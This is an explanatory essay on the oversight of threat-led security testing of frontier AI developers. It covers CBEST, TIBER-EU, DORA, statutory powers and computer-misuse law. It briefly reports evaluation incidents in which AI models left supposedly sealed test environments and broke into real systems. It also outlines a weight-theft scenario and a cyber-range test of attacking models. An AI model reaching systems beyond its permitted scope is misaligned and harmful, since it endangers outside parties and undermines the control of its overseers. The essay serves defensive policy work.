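# Which authority could run threat-led security testing of frontier AI developers

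## What a threat-led test of an AI developer is, and why an authority might oversee it

A threat-led penetration test, or threat-led test, is a controlled attack on an organisation's live systems. Hired testers try to break in using the methods of hostile groups that the organisation faces, while the staff who defend the network do not know about the test. Financial regulators use these tests on banks and on the firms that run payment and clearing systems. UK regulators have done so since 2014 under a scheme called CBEST, and they supervise the repairs afterwards.

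The same method could work for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are among its most valuable assets. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A threat-led test is one way to find out whether the company could stop a determined thief from taking them.

### How the test works

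Before an ordinary penetration test, the client usually defines the targets, names the systems that are off limits, specifies the testers' credentials and writes down when they must stop, according to *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary on security contracts. The testers then report the holes they find in those targets. A threat-led test starts by identifying an adversary who would want to break in, what they would be after and how they normally work. The testers follow that adversary's likely path through technology, people and procedures, so the test also measures whether the defenders notice them.

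An audit involves no attack. The auditor compares the firm's controls with a written standard, and a firm can pass while remaining quite easy to rob. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, give an example from the payment card industry. Some of the scanning tools behind its security certificates missed known vulnerabilities, and firms with serious unrepaired weaknesses sometimes received certificates anyway. (A threat-led test has the opposite limit. It follows a few scenarios, and it gives little information about doors that the imitated attacker had no reason to try.)

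The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the guide for firms that take part in the UK scheme, divides a test into four phases. In the first, initiation, the firm sets the scope by identifying its most important services and the systems that support them. It also appoints a control group, the few people inside the firm who know of the test and manage it. They are at the top of the firm's reporting chain for security incidents, presumably so that if staff notice the simulated attack and report it, the report reaches someone who knows it is a test. Nobody may join or leave the group without the regulator's approval. The firm then hires two independent companies with CBEST accreditation, one to provide threat intelligence and one to carry out the simulated attack.

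In the threat intelligence phase, the intelligence company profiles the groups that could reasonably be expected to target the firm, gathers what they could discover about its key systems, and writes attack scenarios. The testers comment on whether they could carry out the scenarios, then turn them into a draft test plan. In the penetration testing phase, the testers attack the firm and assess how well it detects them and responds. The control group manages the risk of real damage, and the intelligence company supplies further information as the attack develops. In the final phase, closure, the firm finalises a repair plan, the two companies attend a debriefing, and the regulator supervises the firm as it carries out the plan. The regulator later combines the findings from many firms into a report on common weaknesses.

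Secrecy matters throughout the test because defenders who expect an attack behave differently than usual. If the control group even suspects that the test is no longer secret, it must tell the regulator immediately.

Under CBEST, the regulator can ask a firm to undergo a test, oversees each phase and normally receives the unredacted reports, but it does not carry out the attack itself. A testing authority is a body with this role. It selects the firms, oversees the tests, sees the results and follows up on the repairs, and it can leave the attacks to others.

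### What the testers would try to reach

A threat-led test of a bank covers services whose failure would hurt customers or markets. The main target in a test of a frontier AI developer would be the model weights, though training data, model designs and computing infrastructure could matter too.

The attacker everyone has in mind is a state, or a group working for one, with money, skilled people and no need for quick results. Mitch and colleagues doubt that commercial incentives alone will produce adequate defences, especially against such attackers. Besides attacking over the internet, a state can recruit an employee or compromise a supplier whose software the developer installs. The Bank of England found simulations of malicious insiders and supply chain attacks valuable because they test controls inside the network, where defences may be weaker than at the edge.

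A scenario for a developer might therefore start from a researcher's account, move towards the machines that store the weights, and finish with an attempt to send a large file outside the company. Mitch and colleagues describe a limiter on outgoing data, which slows a theft so that the company has time to react, and a test would show whether it does. The testers would probably move a harmless file of similar size, because copying the real weights to an outside machine would expose them in the way the test is meant to help prevent.

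Details like this still have no agreed rules. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures for protecting weights with five existing sets of security standards and guidance. They found no explicit standard for several measures, including attempts by an assessment team to break in and extract the weights. Whoever oversees the first such tests will have to decide what counts as a successful theft.

OpenAI's risk framework gives some idea of what a thief would gain by stealing a model's weights. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cyber capabilities if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI published this definition as it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra, a model with capabilities at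 that level. A thief with Astra's weights could run the model on his own machines, out of reach of OpenAI's monitoring and account checks.

### Testing a model is a different exercise

Governments already do a good deal of testing with AI companies, but they mostly test the models. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not how well its developer is defended. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, describes its main methods in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff put sets of questions to a model, give it tools and multi-step tasks, have experts probe it by hand, and study whether people do a task better with the model's help than without it. In the United States, the White House has settled on a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models, according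 to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a recent example. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and set three OpenAI models to attack it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models were told to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the administrator account in the research part of the network, and were given no further guidance. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

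The setting was easier for the attacker than a real company would be. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a router error let the models reach internal services earlier than the designers intended. But even a flawless version would have tested only the models. Because the company under attack was fictional, Zero Energy could not show whether a foreign intelligence service could steal GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI.

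Mitch and colleagues describe a case in which a red team (a group that plays the attacker) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency spent eight months on the network of a civilian federal agency, imitating a sophisticated state attacker. The team gained access, compromised the network and looked for routes into other systems. Mitch and colleagues estimate that commercial engagements typically last two to three months, and these may miss what a patient attacker would find. The team tested a real network, and its finding concerned that agency's own defences. A threat-led test of an AI developer would likewise produce a finding about that developer's own defences.

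"Red teaming" can mean testing a model or testing its developer's security, so the two are easy to confuse. UK AISI uses "expert red teaming" to mean specialists questioning a model and trying to get round its safeguards. A developer can therefore truthfully report a lot of red teaming even if no one has tried to steal its model weights.

### Why a public body might oversee it

The main argument for oversight is that a developer may bear only part of the harm from a security failure. If its weights are stolen, the developer loses some of its lead over competitors. But if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals or power companies, those losses fall on people who had no say in the developer's security budget. Mitch and colleagues compare this to chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where a breach can hurt outsiders more than the firm, so the firm has too little reason to spend what prevention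 is worth.

Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion, and that a $50 million security measure would lower the chance of theft by one percentage point. The measure would be worth $10 million to the developer and $100 million to society as a whole. Even a careful, honest developer would turn it down if it counted only its own losses. Competition makes this worse, because security work can delay the next model and a rival may not be doing it.

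The same incentives affect any test that a developer commissions for itself. The developer can exclude systems it would rather not have tested, choose a lenient tester, and shelve an embarrassing report. Under CBEST, the firm also hires and pays the testers, but somebody outside the firm sees the findings and checks on the repairs. The UK AI Security Institute makes a similar case for independent evaluation of models, arguing that outside evaluators have no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. An authority that oversees tests at several companies can also notice a weakness they share, which no single developer can see.

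### What developers can answer

Developers can point to red teaming they already do. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* lists "end-to-end red teaming by external specialists" among OpenAI's safeguards. According to Mitch and colleagues, Microsoft and Google keep in-house red teams for their overall security, while Anthropic and OpenAI appear to sometimes bring in outsiders to test their networks. These companies also have money, expertise and valuable secrets to protect, so some testing is to be expected. But outsiders cannot tell from this whether a particular test went near the weights, or what happened to its findings.

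Developers also probably know their systems better than any official will. CBEST allows for this by having the firm's own people supply the technical knowledge and run the test day to day. Developers' greater knowledge is a good argument against an authority that designs every attack itself, but a weaker one against an authority that reviews the scope and reads the report.

The danger of letting outsiders in is harder to dismiss. Mitch and colleagues expect some companies to hesitate over intellectual property, customers' data, disruption, and the chance that finding a weakness will bring more government scrutiny. Specialists also make mistakes, as they did in this year's capability evaluations. SC Media reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems from third-party test environments. In an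 OpenAI evaluation run with the testing company Irregular, a supposedly sealed environment had internet access, and the model broke into a real website whose address matched that of a fictional target. Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one underlying fault. Those tests were meant to be isolated, whereas a threat-led test is deliberately run on live systems, where a mistake could expose the model's weights. The written findings are also dangerous because they would show an attacker where the developer is vulnerable. If an authority could not keep them secret, the developer might be worse off than with no authority at all.

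Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple teaming", in which government testers and the company's defenders work together openly. This would build trust but give up the secrecy that a threat-led test needs to measure how well defenders detect an attack. They also warn that strict security requirements could burden small companies most, or slow American developers while Chinese competitors face no similar rules.

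A stolen model might also give the thief only a brief advantage. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, relies on UK AISI reporting that openly downloadable models trail the frontier by four to six months. He expects cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's to appear in open models during 2027. If so, stealing one model gives roughly half a year's advantage in hacking. That makes any single theft less serious, but half a year is a long time for defenders who don't know about it, and a thief who keeps his access can take the next model too.

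A public authority is not necessarily a competent overseer. According to Mitch and colleagues, US government inspectors found in 2024 that the health-care audit programme for patient data was too narrow to properly assess whether electronic records were protected. A weak authority could give AI developers official approval about as readily as a friendly contractor would approve them.

On balance, the case for some public oversight looks good, because the developers' replies do not address who bears the loss. They do show that the wrong overseer could do harm, so the question is who could oversee the testing of frontier developers, and with what legal powers.

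## How financial supervisors order and oversee a test

Financial supervisors get most of their leverage over testing from the fact that a bank cannot open for business without a regulator's permission. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, licenses and supervises banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The PRA and FCA run CBEST with the Bank of England's directorate for payment and clearing firms. Formally, they only ask firms to take part, but firms know the regulators have other powers they could use.

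### Who decides that a firm undergoes a CBEST

The Bank of England gives three situations in which a firm should undergo a CBEST assessment. The regulator can request one as part of the supervisory cycle. The PRA and FCA regularly agree on a list of firms, which they choose to fit their supervisory strategy and the theme they are examining. A firm can also ask for an assessment as part of its own security programme, if the regulator agrees. After a cyber incident, the regulator may request one to check that the firm has fixed what went wrong.

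The word "request" makes this sound more optional than it is. In the guide's table of who is responsible for each step, the decision on whether a firm undergoes a CBEST belongs to the regulator alone. The firm is not even down as someone to consult. The regulator sends a letter, and the firm should contact its supervisors within 40 working days to get started. (The Bank of England calls this a notification letter in one place and an invitation letter in another, which is about right.)

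### What the regulator does during the test

The regulator begins the scoping document by listing the firm's important business services, meaning those whose disruption could threaten the firm, its customers or the wider financial system. The regulator can therefore insist that the test cover payments, for example. The firm's control group then proposes which computer systems behind each service to include and gives its reasons. The two sides agree on what the testers should attempt, such as stealing data, altering it or making a system unavailable.

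The firm then picks its intelligence company and testers from a register. The Bank of England runs the accreditation with CREST, a membership body for security companies that also examines the individuals who lead the work. The regulator supplies contract clauses that oblige the firm to hand over drafts as well as final documents on request, because the drafts can show whether the firm pressed its testers to soften a finding. The testing companies must also tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of manipulating the test, for example by leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope or warning the defenders. The testers still have a reason to please the client that pays them, but losing accreditation would mean losing every CBEST client at once, which probably matters more to them than one contract.

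The contracts also give testers the permission they legally need. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime under the UK's Computer Misuse Act, and the Bank of England tells testers to make sure they have permission for every system in scope. The test cannot go past the hiring stage until the firm confirms that suitable contracts exist, so it depends on the firm's consent even when the firm could hardly refuse.

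Once the intelligence company has drafted its reports, the regulator hosts a three-hour workshop to review them, and the company finalises them only after taking account of the regulator's comments. During the attack, the testers usually brief the regulator and the control group every week. If the testers get stuck, the control group can, with the regulator's agreement, give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal system, so that they can test the next line of defence. The control group can halt the test at any time if it fears real damage, so operational decisions stay with the people who run the systems.

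The regulator receives the reports "unredacted", but only after the firm has removed personal information and technical details, as it must, such as server names, network addresses and the commands that the testers typed. A regulator might read that the testers reached the payments system through a badly protected administrator account, without learning which account or which server. This is a useful precedent for AI developers worried about a government office holding instructions for stealing their models. The weakness is that the firm itself removes the details, though the regulator can partly check this by questioning the testers at the workshops and the debriefing.

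CBEST has no pass mark. The firm drafts a repair plan, the regulator comments, and they agree on revisions. Supervisors then track the repairs for six to 12 months or longer, and the firm officially confirms when it has closed each action. The test itself takes nine to 12 months on average, so the regulator can easily be involved for two years. The regulator also shares an anonymised thematic report on each round of tests with firms that did not take part.

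### The law behind the request

No Act of Parliament appears to name CBEST. The regulators describe it as part of their supervisory toolkit, and if a firm refused to take part, they would have to use general powers in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

Section 165 of that Act lets the PRA or FCA demand specified information or documents from a firm by written notice. They could use it to obtain the report of a past test, but it would be a stretch to read it as a duty to undergo one. Section 166 lets them require a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whose work the firm pays for. That is closer to CBEST, in which private experts also work at the firm's expense under a regulator's oversight, although a skilled person normally examines a firm's arrangements and doesn't break into its network. The most direct route is section 55M, which lets the PRA attach requirements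 to a firm's permission to do business, including a requirement to take a specified action. Section 55L gives the FCA a similar power. Either regulator could use such a requirement to order a test or the repairs after one. The firm could challenge the requirement before a tribunal, and the regulator would have to show that it had grounds.

A sensible bank is unlikely to refuse a supervisor's request for a test. Refusing would make the regulator more likely to use these powers, and the bank would still need the same supervisors' approval for other things, such as appointing senior managers.

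Because the regulators relied on general powers, they could start CBEST in 2014 and rewrite the guide in 2024 without new legislation. But this only works for a body that already has such powers. A government AI institute without them could adopt the CBEST guide almost unchanged and still be unable to make a developer take part.

### The voluntary stage in the rest of Europe

Other European countries began with voluntary testing. The Dutch central bank launched a Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming scheme, TIBER-NL, in 2016, and in 2018 the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a common framework that other countries could adopt. Central banks generally invited large banks and payment firms to take part and helped them through the process, but no EU law required firms to accept.

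Some central banks kept the staff who ran these tests apart from the staff who supervised the same firms. A bank has little reason to volunteer for a searching test if its supervisor will receive a list of its failings. With a separate team, the bank could treat the test as a way to learn, and the central bank could get a more accurate test.

The idea carried over into the mandatory system. The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules for compulsory tests, "strongly" encourage authorities not to let the officials managing a test supervise the same firm while it lasts. The stated reasons are learning and confidentiality. Authorities that lack the staff or expertise are excepted, and the separation is temporary because the supervisor receives the repair plan at the end. The UK instead puts supervisors and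 cyber specialists on the same CBEST team.

### What DORA made compulsory

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. Article 26, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires selected financial firms to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. The authority can ask for tests more or less often, depending on the firm's risks. The test must run on live systems and cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions. The firm proposes which functions to include, and the authority must validate the choice.

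The European Commission set out which firms must take part. They include systemically important banks, central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial trades, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion of transactions in each of the previous two years. The biggest insurers and trading venues are also included, under their own thresholds. The authority can excuse a listed firm if its risks do not justify a test. It can also add an unlisted firm after weighing factors such as its size, its links to other firms, how easily others could replace it, and how good its defences are.

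A firm has three months from notification to submit an outline plan and name the leader of its control team, and six months to submit a scope document approved by its board. The authority assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, and it must take part in every phase. It must also approve the members of the control team, the scope, the threat intelligence report and the attack plan. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, with weekly reports to the test managers.

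Article 27 of DORA and the Commission's rules under it set the requirements for testers. The EU has no equivalent of the Bank of England's register of accredited companies, so the firm being tested has to collect evidence of the testers' quality. An outside team needs a manager with five years' experience of such work and at least two other testers with two years each. The testing company must supply five references and carry insurance against misconduct and negligence. The authority sees this evidence before the firm signs a contract, and it can block a testing company that falls short or that fails a country's national security requirements. Firms may use their own staff as testers if the authority approves, but they must use outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, may use only outside testers. All firms must get the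 threat intelligence from an outside provider.

After the attack, the control group tells the defenders what has happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders write their own report, with log entries showing what they noticed at each step, and the two teams then replay the attack together. Once the authority has accepted the reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed fix, the staff responsible and the risk of leaving the weakness unfixed.

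The process takes about 14 months from the notification to the repair plan if the firm uses all the time allowed for its own documents, the intelligence work takes the usual four weeks and the attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks. The time the authority takes for approvals is extra. In that time, a frontier developer could release several models and might well move its weights to different machines.

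At the end of the test, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept it instead of ordering their own. The attestation records details such as the dates, the functions tested, whether the testers were the firm's own staff, and which documents the authority examined. It does not certify that the firm's security is good, and a bank receives the same attestation whether its testers captured every target or none.

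DORA also lets each country decide how to organise the job. A country may name one public authority in the financial sector to handle all matters to do with threat-led tests. If it doesn't, a supervisor may delegate some or all of the tasks to another national financial authority, but it keeps the power to decide which firms must undergo a test. The European Central Bank remains responsible for the largest banks in either case. Where the testing authority and the supervisor are different bodies, the European Commission requires them to share any relevant information. So European law already allows the body that runs a test to be separate from the body that supervises the firm, though only within the financial sector. (For the technology suppliers that many financial firms share, the European Union added a separate system of oversight.)

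According to Naskar's *Article 50, Administrative Penalties And Remedial Measures, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*, authorities can demand any document they consider relevant, inspect premises and summon the firm's representatives to give explanations. The EU left the fines to its member states, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) found that the maximum amounts differ considerably. For breaches of DORA in general, The Recursive's *DORA is no longer a deadline* gives ceilings of €2 million in the Czech Republic, €5 million in Germany and the Netherlands, €10 million in Ireland, and €20 million or 10 per cent of turnover in Italy. A large German bank can afford €5 million, which is possibly less than the cost of fixing the weaknesses, so if such banks do comply, fear of the fine is unlikely to be the main reason.

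### Whether compulsion is necessary

The history could support either answer. CBEST has relied on requests for more than a decade. The voluntary TIBER tests worked well enough that the Commission copied their method, including the roles of the different teams, and drew on them for particular rules, such as the 12-week minimum for the attack. Persuasion was evidently enough to start a demanding kind of test and improve it with practice.

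The EU nevertheless made the tests compulsory. Under a voluntary framework, a firm can escape the tests if its home authority never adopts them. Such a framework also tends to attract firms that already take security seriously, rather than those that most need a test. A legal duty deals with both problems and puts all large firms under the same burden, so no bank can save money by declining.

The success of voluntary tests in banking, though, gives only weak support to the hope that AI developers would accept equally searching ones. The main reason is that the volunteers were licensed firms, and the central banks inviting them were often their supervisors or worked closely with their supervisors. Even where the test team was separate from the supervisors, a bank that refused would be turning down an institution it had to deal with for as long as it stayed in business. An AI developer would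 have much less to lose by refusing a government institute.

It is also too early to say whether making the tests compulsory improves security. The Commission's detailed rules appeared in the EU's Official Journal in June 2025, so the first three-year cycle under them is far from over.

Compulsion cannot make a firm helpful. The firm's control group has to explain how the systems work, provide leg-ups when the testers are stuck, and keep the test secret for months. A resentful firm could meet every deadline and still deliver a poor test. This may be why the EU, which made the tests mandatory, still wants authorities to present them as a learning experience.

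The UK has also added a lighter scheme. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) describes STAR-FS (Simulated Targeted Attack & Response for the Finance Sector), which the regulators introduced in 2024 to extend threat-led testing to a wider range of firms. The firm leads a STAR-FS test and keeps the regulator informed, whereas the regulator is closely involved in every phase of a CBEST test. The Bank encourages more firms to use STAR-FS. This makes sense when there are many firms and few officials, because regulators can concentrate on the most important institutions. The case is weaker for frontier AI, where there are only a handful of companies and each one matters. A regulator that is only kept informed is also less likely to notice that a firm has left an important system out of the test.

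### What a continuing relationship adds

Supervisors already know the firm when a CBEST begins. They can draw up the list of important business services because their rules already require firms to identify those services and plan to keep them running. They have read the firm's earlier plans and know which promises it kept. An official who first met the firm at the scoping meeting would have to take most of its account on trust.

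The relationship also changes how the firm behaves. A company that expects to see an inspector once may be tempted to hide an embarrassing system. Hiding it is riskier if the company will deal with the same office for the next 20 years, because one discovered lie will make the office doubt everything it says afterwards. A firm that has seen its supervisor handle bad news sensibly also has less to fear from requesting a test itself, which CBEST allows.

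The Bank of England would like firms to use a different testing company for each CBEST test, because new testers bring different methods. It does not require this, but it "strongly" encourages firms to rotate and says regulators will look more closely at cases where a firm has not done so and seek to understand why. Most firms will presumably rotate. An authority without regular dealings with the firms could publish the same guidance but would have nobody to follow it up.

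A supervisor's familiarity with a firm also carries risks. A supervisor who has approved a firm's security plans for years has some reason to hope the test goes well. Officials and executives who meet every month may become too comfortable with each other, and some officials will hope to work for the firm later. The UK gets continuity by combining the roles, but firms may be less candid if they see the test as an examination. Firms can more easily be candid with a separate test team, but its members know the firm less well and need a good handover to whoever monitors the repairs. It is hard to say which arrangement produces safer banks.

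A new testing authority for AI would start without such a relationship, and a statute couldn't create one. The authority could begin to build one by assigning the same few officials to each developer and staying in touch between tests.

### What the regulators found in 2025

The CBEST thematic report for 2025 covers 13 assessments. The intelligence companies most often based their scenarios on highly capable state attackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and the attacks most often began with a compromised supplier, a deceived employee or an insider. The testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per assessment. The total is hard to interpret because a single attack uses many tactics in sequence, and the Bank doesn't give the number of failed attempts or say how many firms lost control of something important.

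Many of the weaknesses described are elementary. Some firms had not installed security updates or had set up their systems inconsistently. Others had weak passwords, or staff who kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling, so an impostor could use them to get further into the network. Too many accounts had more access than they needed, and some firms had not properly separated their software development systems from the ones that run the business.

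The Bank of England also found weaknesses in firms' ability to detect data leaving their networks. Testers sometimes hid their activity in what looked like ordinary traffic. Large financial firms have known about CBEST since 2014, and some still have trouble spotting such activity. An AI developer whose main worry is the theft of one very large file should probably want an outsider to check its detection, even if its engineers are confident in it.

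As part of each CBEST, a firm scores its own ability to gather and use threat intelligence, and the intelligence company challenges the scores. In 2025 the scores beat their targets in all four areas. They measure a narrower skill than defending a network, so a firm can score well and still have weaknesses that help testers succeed, such as passwords kept in a spreadsheet.

Weak passwords and missing updates are old problems, and the Bank warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying cause in place, so the weaknesses come back. The thematic report does not show whether more than ten years of CBEST have achieved much, because it does not name the firms, say how many had been through an earlier CBEST, or compare its results with previous years. Attackers' methods have also improved, and the testers imitate them, so a firm might be much harder to break into than it was in 2014 and still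 be breached by a good team with several months to spend.

If a firm resets one exposed password but does not give its staff a better place to store passwords, the next testers will find another. The Bank therefore wants firms to check that each repair works and lowers the risk, and it wants risk managers and internal auditors to oversee the repair plan. A supervisor can press for this because it continues to oversee the firm after the test ends. An authority that could order a test but not follow up on the repairs would risk finding the same weakness three years later.

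## The legal powers an AI testing authority would need

A new AI authority would lack a financial supervisor's power to withdraw licences and its general power to impose requirements, so a statute would have to grant each of the eight powers it would need separately. The table sketches how a legislature might word them, though the actual provisions would be much longer.

| Power | Sketch of the wording |
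|---|---|
| 1. Designate the developers covered | "The authority may designate any company that trains a model above the threshold or holds its weights." |
| 2. Order a test and set its date | "A designated developer must undergo a threat-led test on the date in the authority's notice." |
| 3. Approve scope, scenarios and testers | "No test may begin until the authority has approved the systems, the scenarios and the testers in writing." |
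| 4. Make the intrusion lawful | "Conduct within an approved test plan is lawful under computer-misuse and interception law. On an outsider's system, this applies only if the plan names the system and the outsider has had notice." |
| 5. Receive state intelligence and pass it on | "An intelligence service may give the authority information for a test, and the authority may pass it to testers with the necessary clearance." |
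| 6. Obtain full results and keep them secret | "The developer must show the authority the full findings. Nobody who receives them may disclose them except for the purposes of this Act." |
| 7. Require repairs and penalise refusal | "The developer must complete the repair plan on time. The authority may fine a developer that refuses a test, obstructs it or leaves a weakness unrepaired." |
| 8. Share or recognise tests across borders | "The authority may share findings with a listed foreign authority that protects them equally well, and may accept that authority's test in place of its own." |

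### Choosing the developer, the date and the testers

An authority needs the power to designate which developers must be tested, or it can test only those that agree. Mitch and colleagues outline a US statute, SAFE-AI, that would sort developers by how much computation they use in training. Developers that use more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) would face regular audits and penetration tests by government teams. Those that use between 10^23 and 10^26 would face yearly audits, and those that use less could certify themselves.

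The computing power used to train a model is fairly easy to measure, and an authority can know it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But a thief cares about the model's abilities, and a rule based on training would miss companies that hold dangerous weights without having trained anything, such as a cloud host that stores them or a large customer with its own copy. It would be safer to designate these companies too.

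The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend existing cyber rules to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and designated suppliers of essential services, according to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A British data centre that held model weights could therefore fall under the bill even if the developer did not. However, the existing rules concern baseline security and incident reporting, which are much less demanding than a threat-led test.

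A designation can also name the right company but leave out the part that needs testing. The UK Treasury has named five more "critical third parties", suppliers on which the financial sector depends. According to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, regulators will oversee only specific services these suppliers provide to the sector, not their entire operations. An AI statute with a similar limit might cover a developer's chatbot but not the machines used to train its next model.

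The authority should be able to set the date of a test, because a developer would probably choose a quiet month and have its security team tidy the systems first. The authority should also be able to order a test soon after something goes wrong. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) reports that the UK government plans to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, and a near miss at a developer would be a good reason for a test. The developer needs a right to ask for a postponement, because a test during a real intrusion would mainly help the intruder.

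The authority needs the power to approve the scope, scenarios and testers, both to stop a developer from commissioning an easy test and because the testers will learn a working route to the weights. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists "access persistence" among seven security risks of letting outside evaluators examine models, alongside model theft and accidental exposure. Google supported the work, which does not cover access by government regulators. Still, testers who break into a network may leave more behind than evaluators who question a model, so the authority should also approve the testers' exit, including which accounts and software they will remove and who will check.

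### Making the intrusion lawful

A threat-led test consists largely of acts that would be crimes without permission. Section 1 of the UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intruder does not have to intend harm. The maximum sentence is two years. It rises to ten years for unauthorised acts meant to impair a computer, or done recklessly as to whether they will. The maximum is 14 years, or life in the most serious cases, for unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to people, the economy, the environment or national security.

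Only someone with the right to control access "of the kind in question" can permit access to data, so a developer that lets testers look at a file has not necessarily let them copy it. Other acts, such as shutting down a machine, need permission from someone who is responsible for the computer and has the right to decide whether the act may be done.

In a developer's own building, the same people can usually give a tester permission both to read the model's weights and to risk disrupting the machines that hold them. In a rented data centre, the developer may not be able to give both permissions, because it controls access to its weights but the host is responsible for the physical machines and often for the software that divides them among customers. A tester with the developer's permission to read the weights might crash a shared machine while trying to reach them. If a court thought the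 tester reckless, the developer's permission might not protect him.

The offences require knowledge, so a tester who sincerely believes that a server belongs to the developer does not commit the section 1 offence if it turns out to belong to somebody else. The legal risk is greater if the tester carries on after seeing another company's name on the login page. For the more serious offences, causing an act counts as doing it, so an official who directs the testers could also be at risk.

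Liability under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also depends on whether access was authorised. The first offence listed in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2015) applies to someone who "knowingly accessed a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access" and obtained protected government secrets. A similar test applies to the offence more relevant to testers, obtaining information from almost any computer connected to the internet.

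In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant who took money to search a licence-plate database had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job gave him access to the database and his motive was irrelevant. The ruling helps testers who stay within the systems opened to them, but if motive is irrelevant, good intentions won't excuse entering any other system. Testers' written permission therefore has to cover every system they may reach. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has an exception for lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but neither a civilian AI office nor a private testing company is such an agency.

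In 2019, police in Dallas County, Iowa, arrested two security testers who had broken into a courthouse at night. The testers had a valid contract with the state's court administration to test the security of its buildings, but county officials objected that the state had no right to permit a break-in at a county building. The two men spent a night in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges.

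A developer's consent covers the accounts, data and systems that the developer controls. It does not bind these outsiders:

- **Cloud hosts.** The large cloud companies generally let customers test what they rent, within published rules. The rules do not let testers attack the shared machinery underneath or other customers' systems.
- **Suppliers.** The developer cannot permit an attack on a company whose software it installs. Testers can instead start from the position they would have if the supplier had already been compromised, which tests the developer's defences without touching the supplier.
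- **People whose messages the testers intercept.** Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the company that controls a private network can consent to interception on it, which removes the criminal offence. The sender or recipient may still be able to sue if there was no other lawful authority. An employee's husband who writes to her at work has agreed to nothing.

A statute can fill these gaps. Section 10 of the Computer Misuse Act exempts conduct that another enactment authorises or requires, and in England and Wales "enactment" includes regulations as well as Acts of Parliament. Parliament could therefore authorise testers to enter a host's systems without the host's consent. It should probably do this sparingly, since the same host may serve hospitals and banks. Requiring the host to cooperate, and telling a few of its staff in advance, would be safer than an attack that none of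 them expect.

Reforming the Computer Misuse Act may not give threat-led testers enough legal protection. The UK government has promised to reform the Act through a National Security Bill, and Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that campaigners want a statutory defence for legitimate security professionals. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes Portugal's defence, which requires researchers to report vulnerabilities immediately, install no malware, and delete any data within ten days after the problem is fixed. Threat-led testers would deliberately break such conditions, because they stay hidden for weeks and often install software much like an attacker's. A defence also helps only after someone has been charged, and testing companies would rather know beforehand that their work is legal.

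### Who pays if a test harms an outsider

Testing could harm bystanders. For example, if testers crashed a shared storage system in the data centre, a clinic that also rents space there could lose a day's appointments. This is a practical concern because misconfigured AI evaluations reached outside companies in 2026.

Making the test lawful under criminal law does not settle who pays for the damage. English courts generally treat a statute that authorises an activity as excusing the harm the activity unavoidably causes, but not harm caused by carelessness. The clinic could sue the testing company for negligence, but it would have to prove carelessness. Even then, English law seldom allows a stranger to recover purely financial losses in negligence.

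The clinic might have a claim under its contract with the host, but that contract may well limit compensation to a partial refund. The host could then seek compensation from the developer, and the developer from the testers and their insurer. The clinic is unlikely to get much from the regulator. The PRA and FCA are immune from damages claims unless they act in bad faith or breach human rights, and a new testing authority would presumably ask for the same protection.

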